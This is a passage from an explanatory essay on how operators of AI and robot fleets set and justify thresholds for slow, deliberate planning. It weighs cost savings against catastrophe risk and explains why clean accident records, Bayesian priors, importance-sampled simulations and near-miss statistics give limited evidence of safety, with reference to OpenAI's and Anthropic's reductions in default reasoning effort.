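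The implied price applies to the last few calls that the manager gave up. Giving up the earlier calls saved more money for each added catastrophe. The first $10 million of annual savings adds one catastrophe about every seven years, while the final $5 million, from cutting the call rate from 10% to 5%, adds one about every two years and three months. The whole cut saves about $26 million for each extra catastrophe. Somebody who values a catastrophe at $25 million and looks only at that average could approve the full cut, even though stopping at a call rate of about 12% would cost less once the catastrophes are counted.

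A manager may never have thought about this implied price of a catastrophe, which can change even if the threshold stays the same. If better hardware cut the cost of a planning call to a tenth of a cent and the fleet still planned on 5% of decisions, the implied price would fall to $650,000. Keeping it at $6.5 million would require a lower threshold and more planning. People who set a fixed target, such as five calls per episode, therefore have to revisit it whenever computing becomes cheaper.

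The price may also reflect who pays. Suppose a catastrophe does $120 million of damage, mostly to bystanders, and the fleet's owner expects to pay only $6.5 million of it. The 5% call rate is then the cheapest for the owner, but the bystanders would want 25%. The cost of planning raises the threshold here because the owner pays for the planning while bystanders suffer most of the damage when it isn't done. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't change the owner's choice, but liability for the full damage would, as would a miss budget that the owner can't relax.

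### Savings that show and losses that don't

With ten dangers a year, the fleet's operators would probably find out that they had cut the call rate too far. At a call rate of 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year is 62%, up from 18% before the cut.

Now suppose dangers are a hundred times rarer, so the fleet meets one every ten years. The same cut still saves $20 million a year, because nearly all planning calls are for safe decisions. The extra misses would cause about one more catastrophe every 130 years. A manager who made the cut and stayed for five years would save $100 million, with a 96% chance that the cut caused no catastrophe in that time.

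The cut might be right. The fleet would save $2.6 billion in 130 years, which justifies the cut if a catastrophe costs $1 billion but not if it costs $10 billion. At this lower base rate, a 5% call rate implies a price of about $650 million per catastrophe instead of $6.5 million. The two fleets would have the same thresholds and bills, and almost identical logs. Whether the manager has put a reasonable price on a catastrophe depends on π, which nobody can determine from those logs.

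Investigating the cancelled calls wouldn't help much. The cut removes about two billion calls a year, and even with the higher base rate, fewer than one of them on average would have coincided with a danger. An engineer who reviewed a million cancelled calls would have a 99.96% chance of finding that every one had been unnecessary, and could honestly report this as evidence for the cut.

Repeated small cuts make this worse. If the fleet with one danger every ten years starts at a call rate of 25% and halves it after every year without a catastrophe, by the tenth year it plans on only 0.05% of decisions and misses 62% of dangers. It still has about a 76% chance of getting through all ten years without a catastrophe. Each cut would then look like a success, even though the fleet was missing a larger share of dangers every year.

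The savings would also shrink as the risk grew, from $12.5 million a year for the first halving to about $50,000 for the one before the tenth year. A manager who compared each saving with the implied price would have stopped halving well before then, even though the number of accidents so far would have given no reason to stop.

### Two companies that cut back on thinking

Two recent decisions about AI products show how this pressure works when the drawbacks of thinking less are easier to see. Both concern answer quality and waiting time, and neither shows a company raising a threshold that protected people against catastrophes.

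In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, which sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faulty routing after complaints. The router increased the use of reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used these models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

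On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on Go, its cheapest subscription. They would get the fast model unless they chose reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told WIRED, which first reported the change, that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat. WIRED's unnamed source instead said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning could take minutes, an explanation The Decoder repeats.

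Cost is the other obvious explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not checking which model they were using. This is an inference, and OpenAI's published explanation doesn't mention cost. But OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, and that fits the cost explanation at least as well as the one about choice.

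Anthropic made a similar cut in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and has been more open about what went wrong. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. It also helped users stay within their usage limits.

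Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible so that users could raise it, but most left it at medium. On 7 April the company restored high effort as the default and called the earlier switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

Users complained quickly, but the reversal took 34 days. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and that its own use and tests didn't at first reproduce the problems. A separate bug, introduced on 26 March, was also making Claude forgetful in some sessions, so the lower effort can't account for all the complaints from the last twelve days. Still, there were many users, the failures were frequent, and the operator wanted to know about them. Users wouldn't have noticed a rise in the miss rate for a danger that occurs once in a billion decisions.

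In a third case, part of the reduction was accidental. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally shortened the time for "Extended", the setting for people who wanted more thinking. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February. An update unrelated to safety could accidentally change a deliberation threshold in the same way.

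### When a higher threshold is justified

OpenAI relaxed one trigger that had a safety purpose two months before it withdrew the router from free users. It had announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, saying that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The system was in testing by 28 September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it worked message by message, much like the routing of questions that need extra thought.

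On 3 October the company began sending these conversations to its fast model instead, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. OpenAI said that after an update, the fast model handled such questions just as well and could answer sooner. The Decoder and Gizmodo connect the end of this routing with the December change, but the release notes date the switch to October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced the default model's unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts worked on the update.

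This change makes sense if the fast model really has become as good as the slow one, because calling the slow one would then only make a person in distress wait. The evidence comes from the company's own tests, and cutting bad responses by 65% to 80% still leaves 20% to 35% of them. But conversations about distress are common enough for experts to write examples, grade the answers and compare the two models directly, and a company could repeat the comparison after every update. The fleet, with only ten dangers a year, has no such set of examples.

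Its designers could still have a good case for planning less. Suppose training makes the fast policy safe in nine out of ten of the situations that used to be dangerous, so only one danger a year remains. The trigger could then miss 19% of dangers and the fleet would stay within its budget of 0.2 catastrophes a year. If the remaining dangers' scores are distributed as before, the fleet could raise its threshold from 0.67 to 2.13 and plan on 1.7% of decisions instead of 25%, saving about $23 million a year.

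That calculation assumes the remaining dangers are typical of the old ones, and they may not be. Training probably fixes the conspicuous dangers first, because those are the ones that reach the planner and become training examples. In the worst case, it would remove the nine with the highest trigger scores and leave the one with the lowest. The remaining dangers would then all score below about 1.72, and a threshold of 2.13 would miss them all. The fleet would have one catastrophe a year, five times both its budget and its rate before the improvement.

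Even in that worst case, the designers could safely raise the threshold a little, to 0.93, and plan on 18% of decisions. Ignoring the fast policy's improvement and leaving the threshold unchanged would waste about $7.5 million a year. How far they can reduce planning from 18% toward 1.7% depends on the trigger scores of the remaining dangers, so they can't determine it from a general improvement in the fast policy's performance.

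Delay is a second reason to raise the threshold in the cases described earlier where stopping to plan is itself dangerous or leaves no time to act. This argument is easily stretched to cover delays that are only inconvenient. A frozen screen annoyed Claude Code's users, and a slow answer may have driven some people away from ChatGPT, but neither delay hurt anyone the way a car stopping on a motorway would. An operator who wants a higher threshold because planning is slow should be able to name the harm the delay causes and estimate it in the same units as the catastrophes.

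Someone who proposes raising a threshold can say how much money it will save. They could also be required to state how many extra misses they expect, which base rate they assumed, and what price the new threshold puts on a catastrophe. For the fleet's cut from 25% to 5%, they would report savings of $20 million a year, 0.77 more catastrophes a year, and a price of $6.5 million per catastrophe. With the lower base rate, they would report the same savings, one more catastrophe every 130 years, and a price of $650 million per catastrophe. The people who approve the cut would then at least have to consider which base rate applies to their fleet.

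## What a record without catastrophes can prove

A clean accident record can be weak evidence that a threshold is low enough, though an operator will probably point to it. In the example above, a manager who halved the call rate after every clean year still had about a 76% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. A short calculation shows how much a clean record can prove, and how long it would have to be to support the fleet's limit of 0.2 catastrophes a year.

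### The rule of three

Let r be the chance that a decision ends in catastrophe, and suppose that decisions are independent. The chance that n decisions in a row all end safely is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nr) when r is small. It falls to 5% when nr = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After n clean decisions, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is therefore

r ≤ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. The same reasoning gives the 299 dangerous examples needed to certify a 1% miss rate, but here n includes every decision, safe or dangerous. The bound means that a system with a catastrophe rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of making n decisions without a catastrophe. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n.

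At 10 billion decisions a year, the fleet's limit is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ catastrophes per decision. The upper bound after n decisions without a catastrophe is 3/n, which falls to that limit at n = 150 billion, or after fifteen years. After one year without a catastrophe, the upper bound is still three catastrophes a year, fifteen times the limit.

More robots wouldn't shorten the wait if the yearly limit for the whole fleet stayed the same. A fleet ten times as large would collect 150 billion decisions in eighteen months, but each decision would have to be ten times as safe, so showing that would take 1.5 trillion decisions.

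The test also rejects most fleets that meet the limit. A fleet exactly at the limit would average three catastrophes in fifteen years and has only a 5% chance of having none. Even a fleet that planned at every decision, and so averaged only 0.1 catastrophes a year, would have a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a fleet would need to average one catastrophe in about 290 years, a rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. If one catastrophe occurs, the fleet needs a record of about 24 years in total, with no others, to support the same claim.

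### Different triggers with the same record

The rate r covers the whole system. It equals π[μ + (1 − μ)q], the expression behind the miss budget, where π is the base rate, μ is the miss rate and q is the planner failure rate. A clean record limits r but can't show which of these three rates is small. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Four invented fleets show how much this matters. Each makes 10 billion decisions a year and averages 0.2 catastrophes.

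| Fleet | Dangers a year | Miss rate | Planner failure rate | Chance of five clean years | Catastrophes a year if it faced ten dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trigger, dangerous environment | 10 | 1% | 1% | 37% | 0.2 |
| Perfect trigger, weaker planner | 10 | 0% | 2% | 37% | 0.2 |
| Planning on a random 25% of decisions | 0.27 | 75% | 1% | 37% | 7.5 |
| No planning at all | 0.2 | 100% | Not applicable | 37% | 10 |

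Nobody could tell these fleets apart by counting catastrophes. The records of the bottom two reflect safe surroundings, and in a more dangerous place those fleets would have dozens of times as many catastrophes as the others.

An engineer has to assume a base rate of dangers to turn a clean record into a limit on the miss rate. If the fleet faces ten dangers a year, fifteen clean years imply a miss rate of at most about 1%. With one danger a year, the limit is 19%. At 0.2 dangers a year or fewer, the record is compatible with a trigger that misses every danger.

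The planner's logs could help, because they can show when the planner predicted that the fast policy's action would cause a catastrophe and chose another. Suppose the logs contain 149 such rescues over fifteen years with no catastrophes. Since a missed danger always ends in catastrophe, an engineer who trusted the logs could conclude with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 2% of dangers, without assuming a base rate.

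But those logs would have to be extremely accurate. The fleet calls its planner 2.5 billion times a year, so if the planner wrongly predicted a catastrophe in one call in 100 million, the logs would show 25 rescues a year that never happened. The fleet that plans at random makes just as many calls, so its logs could look just as good.

### Testing for a million years

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before anyone proposed fleets of learning robots. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability required of such software. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. For a ten-hour mission at 10⁻⁹, they calculated how long a test would run, on average, before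 the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A useful estimate would take even longer, because an estimate based on one failure has a large statistical error. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies. That assumption doesn't suit cheap software running on many machines. By the same arithmetic, a million copies would produce a first failure in about fourteen months, but testing that many would in effect mean releasing the product, and the public would bear the risk.

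Faster testing helps systems that handle few inputs. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, software that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but software that handles one an hour needs 32 years, and one a day only sixteen months. The requirement limits failures per hour of operation, so a system with fewer inputs per hour can tolerate a higher chance of failure on each. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice. A flight-control system needs at least about ten inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right.

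At a tenth of a second each, 150 billion simulated decisions would take one computer about 475 years, but 1,000 computers would finish in under six months. The fleet's designers could therefore run that many, but they would struggle to make the simulator produce the same kinds of danger as the real world, and as often, because nobody has seen some of those dangers.

Testing the parts separately and multiplying their failure rates isn't safe either, because the parts may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each written by a separate team, with a vote to settle disagreements. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together once in several billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably find none. An engineer might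 take that as proof of independence and overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a similar argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, they give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ without failing. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. After fifteen clean years, the fleet would have a 94% chance of a clean sixteenth year but only an even chance of fifteen more.

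Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the number of demands a system must handle without a failure for 99% confidence in its failure rate: about 4,600 for a rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A shutdown system can have such a target because it acts only when something else has gone wrong, whereas the fleet's robots act 10 billion times a year.

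Littlewood also distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service. Some airliners have since built up excellent records that support the claims made for them, so an unproven system may be very safe. The fleet may also be within its limit already, but its operators would need fifteen years of clean operation to show it from the record alone.

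### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three leaves out everything known before the first decision. Designers may have analysed the code, tested the system on artificial dangers or watched a similar one in use. A Bayesian assessor uses this evidence to give each possible failure rate a prior probability, then updates those probabilities as the system makes more decisions without a catastrophe.

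Few people could justify a probability for every possible rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few judgements, such as "there is a 90% chance that the rate is below this figure". It then uses the full set of prior probabilities that gives the least confidence in the system while still agreeing with those judgements.

Suppose the fleet's designers are 90% confident, before it starts work, that it will average no more than one catastrophe in ten years, the best its planner can manage. In the least favourable case that fits this judgement, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1 a year and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit of 0.2. After t clean years, the odds that the fleet is within its limit are

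(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.1t).

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after seven and a half years, half the time that the rule of three requires. Designers who were only 50% confident at the start would need 29 years. To reach 95% in fifteen years, designers would have to start at about 81%. Prior evidence helps a great deal if it is strong, but the designers still have to explain where their 90% came from.

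The shape of the prior can matter as much as its strength. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many demands a system must handle without failure to have a 99% probability of succeeding on the next 46. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the system needs 4,602. If the assessor keeps only that prior's total probability for each of three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst about how the probability is spread within each range, the system needs 46,861. About nine-tenths of those demands are needed only because the assessor no longer assumes a smooth spread of probability, which no evidence supported.

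A single failure raised the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one. The higher totals include the failed demand. Both calculations start from a pessimistic view, since a uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability on failure rates above one in 10,000. An assessor with good evidence would start with a less pessimistic prior. But Salako and Muhammad accept that for extremely demanding targets the prior judgements will strongly influence the result, and they cite Butler and Finelli on why testing alone is often infeasible for such targets.

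### When the clean decisions aren't independent

All these calculations assume that each decision is an independent test. The fleet's decisions aren't independent, because its robots share one fast policy and one trigger and may spend years in similar conditions.

Clustering alone can make the rule of three fail. If a fleet's catastrophes come ten at a time, once every 50 years on average, it has a 74% chance of going fifteen years without one. If they were independent and happened at the same average rate, that chance would be only 5%. The fleet with clustered catastrophes would need 150 clean years to support the claim that fifteen would support if catastrophes were independent.

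*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) builds doubt about independence into conservative Bayesian inference. In its model, x is the chance that a demand causes a failure, and λ is the chance that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is 1, every later outcome repeats the first, so a system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would have a probability of nearly 0.9999 of passing a test of any length.

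They applied the model to a nuclear protection system whose target was no more than one failure per 10,000 demands. Three imaginary assessors began with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that it met this target. Each allowed a 5% chance that the test results were positively correlated, meaning that successes tend to follow successes. As tests without a failure accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. Assessors who assumed the results were independent would have become steadily more confident.

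More successes can, surprisingly, reduce confidence. If a system is sure to fail occasionally, a long enough run of successes becomes hard to believe, and the assessor starts to suspect that the tests were too easy or that nobody was recognising the failures.

A formula in a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows the effect on the fleet. Suppose the fleet's designers are again 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1 a year, but allow a 1% chance that outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that a clean record would be just as likely at a rate above the limit.

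| Clean years | Confidence that the fleet is within its limit, assuming independence | The same, with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 93% |
| 11 | 96% | 94% |
| 15 | 98% | 93% |
| 30 | 99% | 81% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 38% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence never reaches 95%. Even a fleet that averages 0.1 catastrophes a year has a 5% chance of going thirty years without one, so by then that low rate is also an unlikely explanation for the record.

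This collapse does not happen if the system might be perfect. In the companion paper's nuclear example, an assessor is 70% confident that the protection system has no faults. A faultless system would pass every test, so clean tests can keep raising confidence. Confidence still has a ceiling, about 93% if the assessor allows a 5% chance of positive correlation.

The paper also gives 99% upper bounds on the failure rate after 100,000 clean tests. If the system might be faultless and the tests are independent, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the system can't be faultless, the bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with independent tests, but a 0.35% prior chance that the tests are positively correlated raises it to 0.1, so the assessor can rule out only failure rates above one in ten. Salako and Zhao don't expect software for self-driving cars to be faultless, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The fleet's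 fast policy shouldn't be expected to be faultless either, for the same reason.

The method assumes perfect correlation because that is the least favourable case, but the assumption is extreme, so the falling curves are a poor guide to what to believe about a particular fleet. They do show which evidence is missing. The fleet's operators could check that the robots have worked in varied conditions and that someone would have noticed and reported a catastrophe. A failure can also help, since a system that has both failed and succeeded can't be perfectly correlated. In some of Salako and Zhao's examples, confidence approaches certainty after a few early failures, but only after a great many more successes.

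### How much of the record survives a change

The fleet will probably change within fifteen years. Its engineers will retrain the fast policy, someone will move the threshold, and the robots will start working in new places. Each change affects a different part of π[μ + (1 − μ)q].

Lowering the threshold weakens the evidence from the record less than other changes do. The system still plans in every case where it used to, and in some new ones, so the miss rate can't rise. The old upper bound still holds as long as the extra planning does no harm through delay or bad plans.

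An operator who has waited fifteen years to prove that the fleet is within its limit can't use that proof to justify raising the threshold. Cutting the call rate from 25% to 5% gives the fast policy about two billion decisions a year that the planner used to make. For those decisions, the old record contains only the outcomes of the planner's actions, so it can't show how the fast policy's actions would have turned out.

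A new environment changes the base rate and may change the trigger scores too. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and in 2000 he knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. In the earlier example of warehouses and streets, the fleet's one billion street decisions a year include five dangers. If the whole fleet moves to the streets, it will face 50 dangers a year and, with the same miss rate and planner, have one catastrophe a year, five times the limit. Fifteen years without a catastrophe before the move would include only 15 billion street decisions, so the rule of three would allow up to two catastrophes a year after it.

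Retraining the policy leaves the planner unchanged but can change which decisions are dangerous. It may also change the trigger scores, if they come from the policy's own networks, so the old threshold may no longer have the same effect. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then, because a bad fix could do unlimited damage.

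That rule would leave the fleet's engineers with almost no evidence. If they retrained the policy every three months, each version would make at most 2.5 billion decisions. A quarter without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 12 catastrophes a year, which is more than the ten the fleet would have if it never planned.

Engineers retrain a policy to improve it, so ignoring the earlier record seems too harsh. With a reliability growth model, they can use that record by tracking how the failure rate changes as they remove faults, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

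Later fixes also tend to help less, because frequent faults show up first. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one of these rare faults barely changes the overall failure rate, and a mistake in the repair could add a much more frequent fault.

Salako and Zhao describe a compromise from later work on conservative inference, in which an assessor can apply part of an old record to a replacement system or a new environment if there is evidence that failures are no more likely than before. The fleet's engineers would need such evidence for every update. Quarterly retraining would mean about 60 updates in fifteen years. If each had an independent 99% chance of making the fleet no worse, the chance that none made it worse would be only 55%.

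## Evidence that can stand in for catastrophes nobody has seen

The fleet's engineers can't wait fifteen years for a clean record, especially if they retrain the fast policy every three months. They could get evidence sooner by simulating dangers, counting near misses, extrapolating from the riskiest cases in a test, or running the planner on some of the decisions that didn't trigger it. Each method produces data in days or months, but none of the data are real catastrophes. The engineers therefore need an assumption to estimate the risk of a real catastrophe from what they measured.

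### Making dangers common in a simulator

In a faithful simulation of the fleet's work, dangers would be as rare as they are in reality. With *importance sampling*, engineers make them more common and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of an episode x in ordinary operation and G(x) its probability in the test. After n simulated episodes, the estimate is

accident rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

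where h is 1 if the episode ends in an accident and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/G is the episode's weight. An accident that the test made a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out from behind a parked van in one delivery in a million, and that engineers make this happen in half of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 1,000 of the 5,000 deliveries with a child, the fast policy's action would hit the child. The trigger misses 50 of these cases, and the planner prevents the other 950 accidents. Each of the 50 accidents has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.000002/10,000, or one accident in 100 million deliveries. Plain simulation would need about five billion deliveries to produce 50 accidents.

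The engineers also learn that the trigger misses 5% of these dangers. They can measure this in a simulator by switching off the planner and seeing what the fast policy would have done, which they couldn't learn from an accident record. The 5% doesn't depend on how often children run out. If they do so in one delivery in 100,000, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, but the miss rate for this danger is still 5%. The weights affect the miss rate only when engineers combine several kinds of danger.

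A simulator could therefore produce in a day the 299 dangerous examples needed for certification, which the fleet would take about thirty years to encounter. But the certificate would apply only to the mix of dangers in the simulator. The formula is right on average only if every episode that can end in an accident has some chance of appearing in the test. If the simulator contains no glass doors, the estimate leaves out accidents with glass doors, and nobody could tell this from the results.

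Engineers also have to guess well which episodes to make more common. In the example, deliveries without a child have a weight of about 2, so a single accident in one of them would raise the estimate from one in 100 million to one in 5,000.

### A test on simulated highways

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used importance sampling to test two driving programs. The researchers built a highway simulator in which other vehicles brake, accelerate and change lanes as often as real drivers did in recordings from Michigan. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make, they multiplied its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. At each dangerous moment, they picked the vehicle whose manoeuvres had the highest total and made its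 most threatening manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles drove normally.

They changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car because the weights of separate changes multiply, and importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of altered variables grows.

One of the programs, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed in 4.6% of these 400-metre tests. After reweighting, its estimated rate was one crash in 1.54 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 23,000 tests, about 6,000 times fewer than the 141 million needed in plain simulation. The other program, built from standard models of driving, needed about 500 times fewer tests than in plain simulation.

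Feng and colleagues also ran the plain simulation, and the reweighted rates for the reinforcement-learning program agreed with its rates for each of five types of crash. This is good evidence that the correction works, but it doesn't test whether the simulator resembles a real highway, because both sets of results came from the same simulator.

The size of the saving varies widely. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) reports a 2,000- to 20,000-fold saving in tests where another vehicle cuts in front of the car. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tests a complete driving system, including the networks that interpret its sensor readings, and reports only a 2- to 20-fold saving over plain simulation. The two studies used different scenarios, so the added networks may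 not explain the whole difference. A 6,000-fold saving would cut the fleet's 475 computer-years of simulation to about a month, but a 20-fold saving would leave about 24 years.

### What the simulator has to get right

A simulator can reveal dangers that its designers never thought of. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. They estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found, without looking for it, that the car could get stuck in a small roundabout after planning a new path around a vehicle that had edged in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

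That fault came from a new combination of things the simulator already contained, but a simulator can't reveal a danger if it leaves out the cause. In these tests, the team bypassed the software that interprets Autoware's sensor data and gave Autoware the true position of every object, a simplification they acknowledge. Doing the same in tests of most triggers would defeat their purpose, because the simulated robot would be given the position of every glass door and its trigger score would depend on that information.

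The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains how the simulated traffic becomes dangerous. Each driver occasionally ignores one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to red-light violations, dangerous cut-ins and conflicts at roundabouts. The designers then adjust how often each type of human error occurs until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. In the test town, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles of human driving, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

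The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the designers calibrated the simulator to achieve it. The fleet's engineers couldn't do the same, because they have no record of catastrophes. Even good records have limits, since people might drive differently around an automated car, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* notes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how existing simulations of dangerous traffic represent driver behavior, vehicle movement and the frequency of each situation.

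Engineers can also design dangerous situations by hand. The Michigan team prepared 14 kinds of test, and Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. A result like this is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety, because the method assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass others with similar speeds and distances. The worked example, in which a vehicle cuts in, goes further and assumes no hidden failures near a passed case. The roundabout fault appeared only at particular positions, so it is the kind of failure this assumption rules out.

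### Near misses

For every accident, there are usually many near misses, which engineers can count. They need a measure that changes gradually between an ordinary encounter and an accident. Traffic researchers often use *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They record the smallest value in each encounter and measure how quickly encounters become rarer as that value approaches zero, when the vehicles collide.

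Suppose the fleet's robots come within 1.5 seconds of hitting someone 200 times a year, within 1 second 20 times, and within half a second twice. The number falls tenfold with each half-second. If that pattern holds down to zero seconds, they will hit someone about 0.2 times a year. The engineers could estimate the catastrophe rate after one year, even if no robot had hit anyone.

*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, supplies a more general curve. If c is the cutoff that defines a near miss, the share of near misses that end in a collision is

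R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets how fast near misses become rarer and ξ sets the shape of the tail. The steady tenfold fall corresponds to ξ close to zero. The forecast is very sensitive to ξ. If four of the year's near misses had come within half a second instead of two, a curve with ξ = 0.2 would fit the counts well, and the forecast would rise from 0.2 collisions a year to about 1.3.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that this method needs no accident records and doesn't assume a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. Both features suit the fleet.

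Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used simulated near misses to predict crashes at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, once with a standard rule-based driving model and once with one trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. Near misses from the trained model gave crash predictions in line with police records, while the rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions.

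When they counted the learned model's simulated crashes instead, the predictions were poor. They had expected this, because traffic recordings contain many near misses but hardly any crashes to learn from. The fleet's simulated dangers could have the same problem. A learned simulator may be realistic until just before an accident but unrealistic in how the accident happens.

The successful predictions are encouraging, but the test was not demanding. The police records covered three years, and a junction with three crashes in that time has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, so quite different predictions would fit that record. The crashes were also ordinary, and some only damaged property.

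Near misses can predict catastrophes only if both come from the same process. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicitly, treating collisions as the most extreme cases on a spectrum of traffic interactions. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that detects people but sometimes brakes late, since braking slightly late is common and braking much too late is rare.

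The kitchen robot's loose pan handle doesn't fit on such a spectrum, because it holds for thousands of trips and then comes off without a series of smaller spills beforehand. Similarly, a robot that can't detect glass doors drives at normal speed through the open ones and into the first closed one, without braking late for any of them. If it narrowly misses a glass panel, it won't record a near miss, because its sensors didn't detect the panel.

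The relation between near misses and catastrophes also has to hold after engineers act to reduce near misses. Suppose they train the fast policy to keep farther away from every person it detects. Near misses will become much rarer, but accidents with people the robot fails to detect will be as common as before. Estimating catastrophes from the old ratio would then make the fleet look safer than it is. A rise in near misses is therefore a good reason to investigate or lower the deliberation threshold, but a low count is weak evidence that the threshold is safe.

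### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

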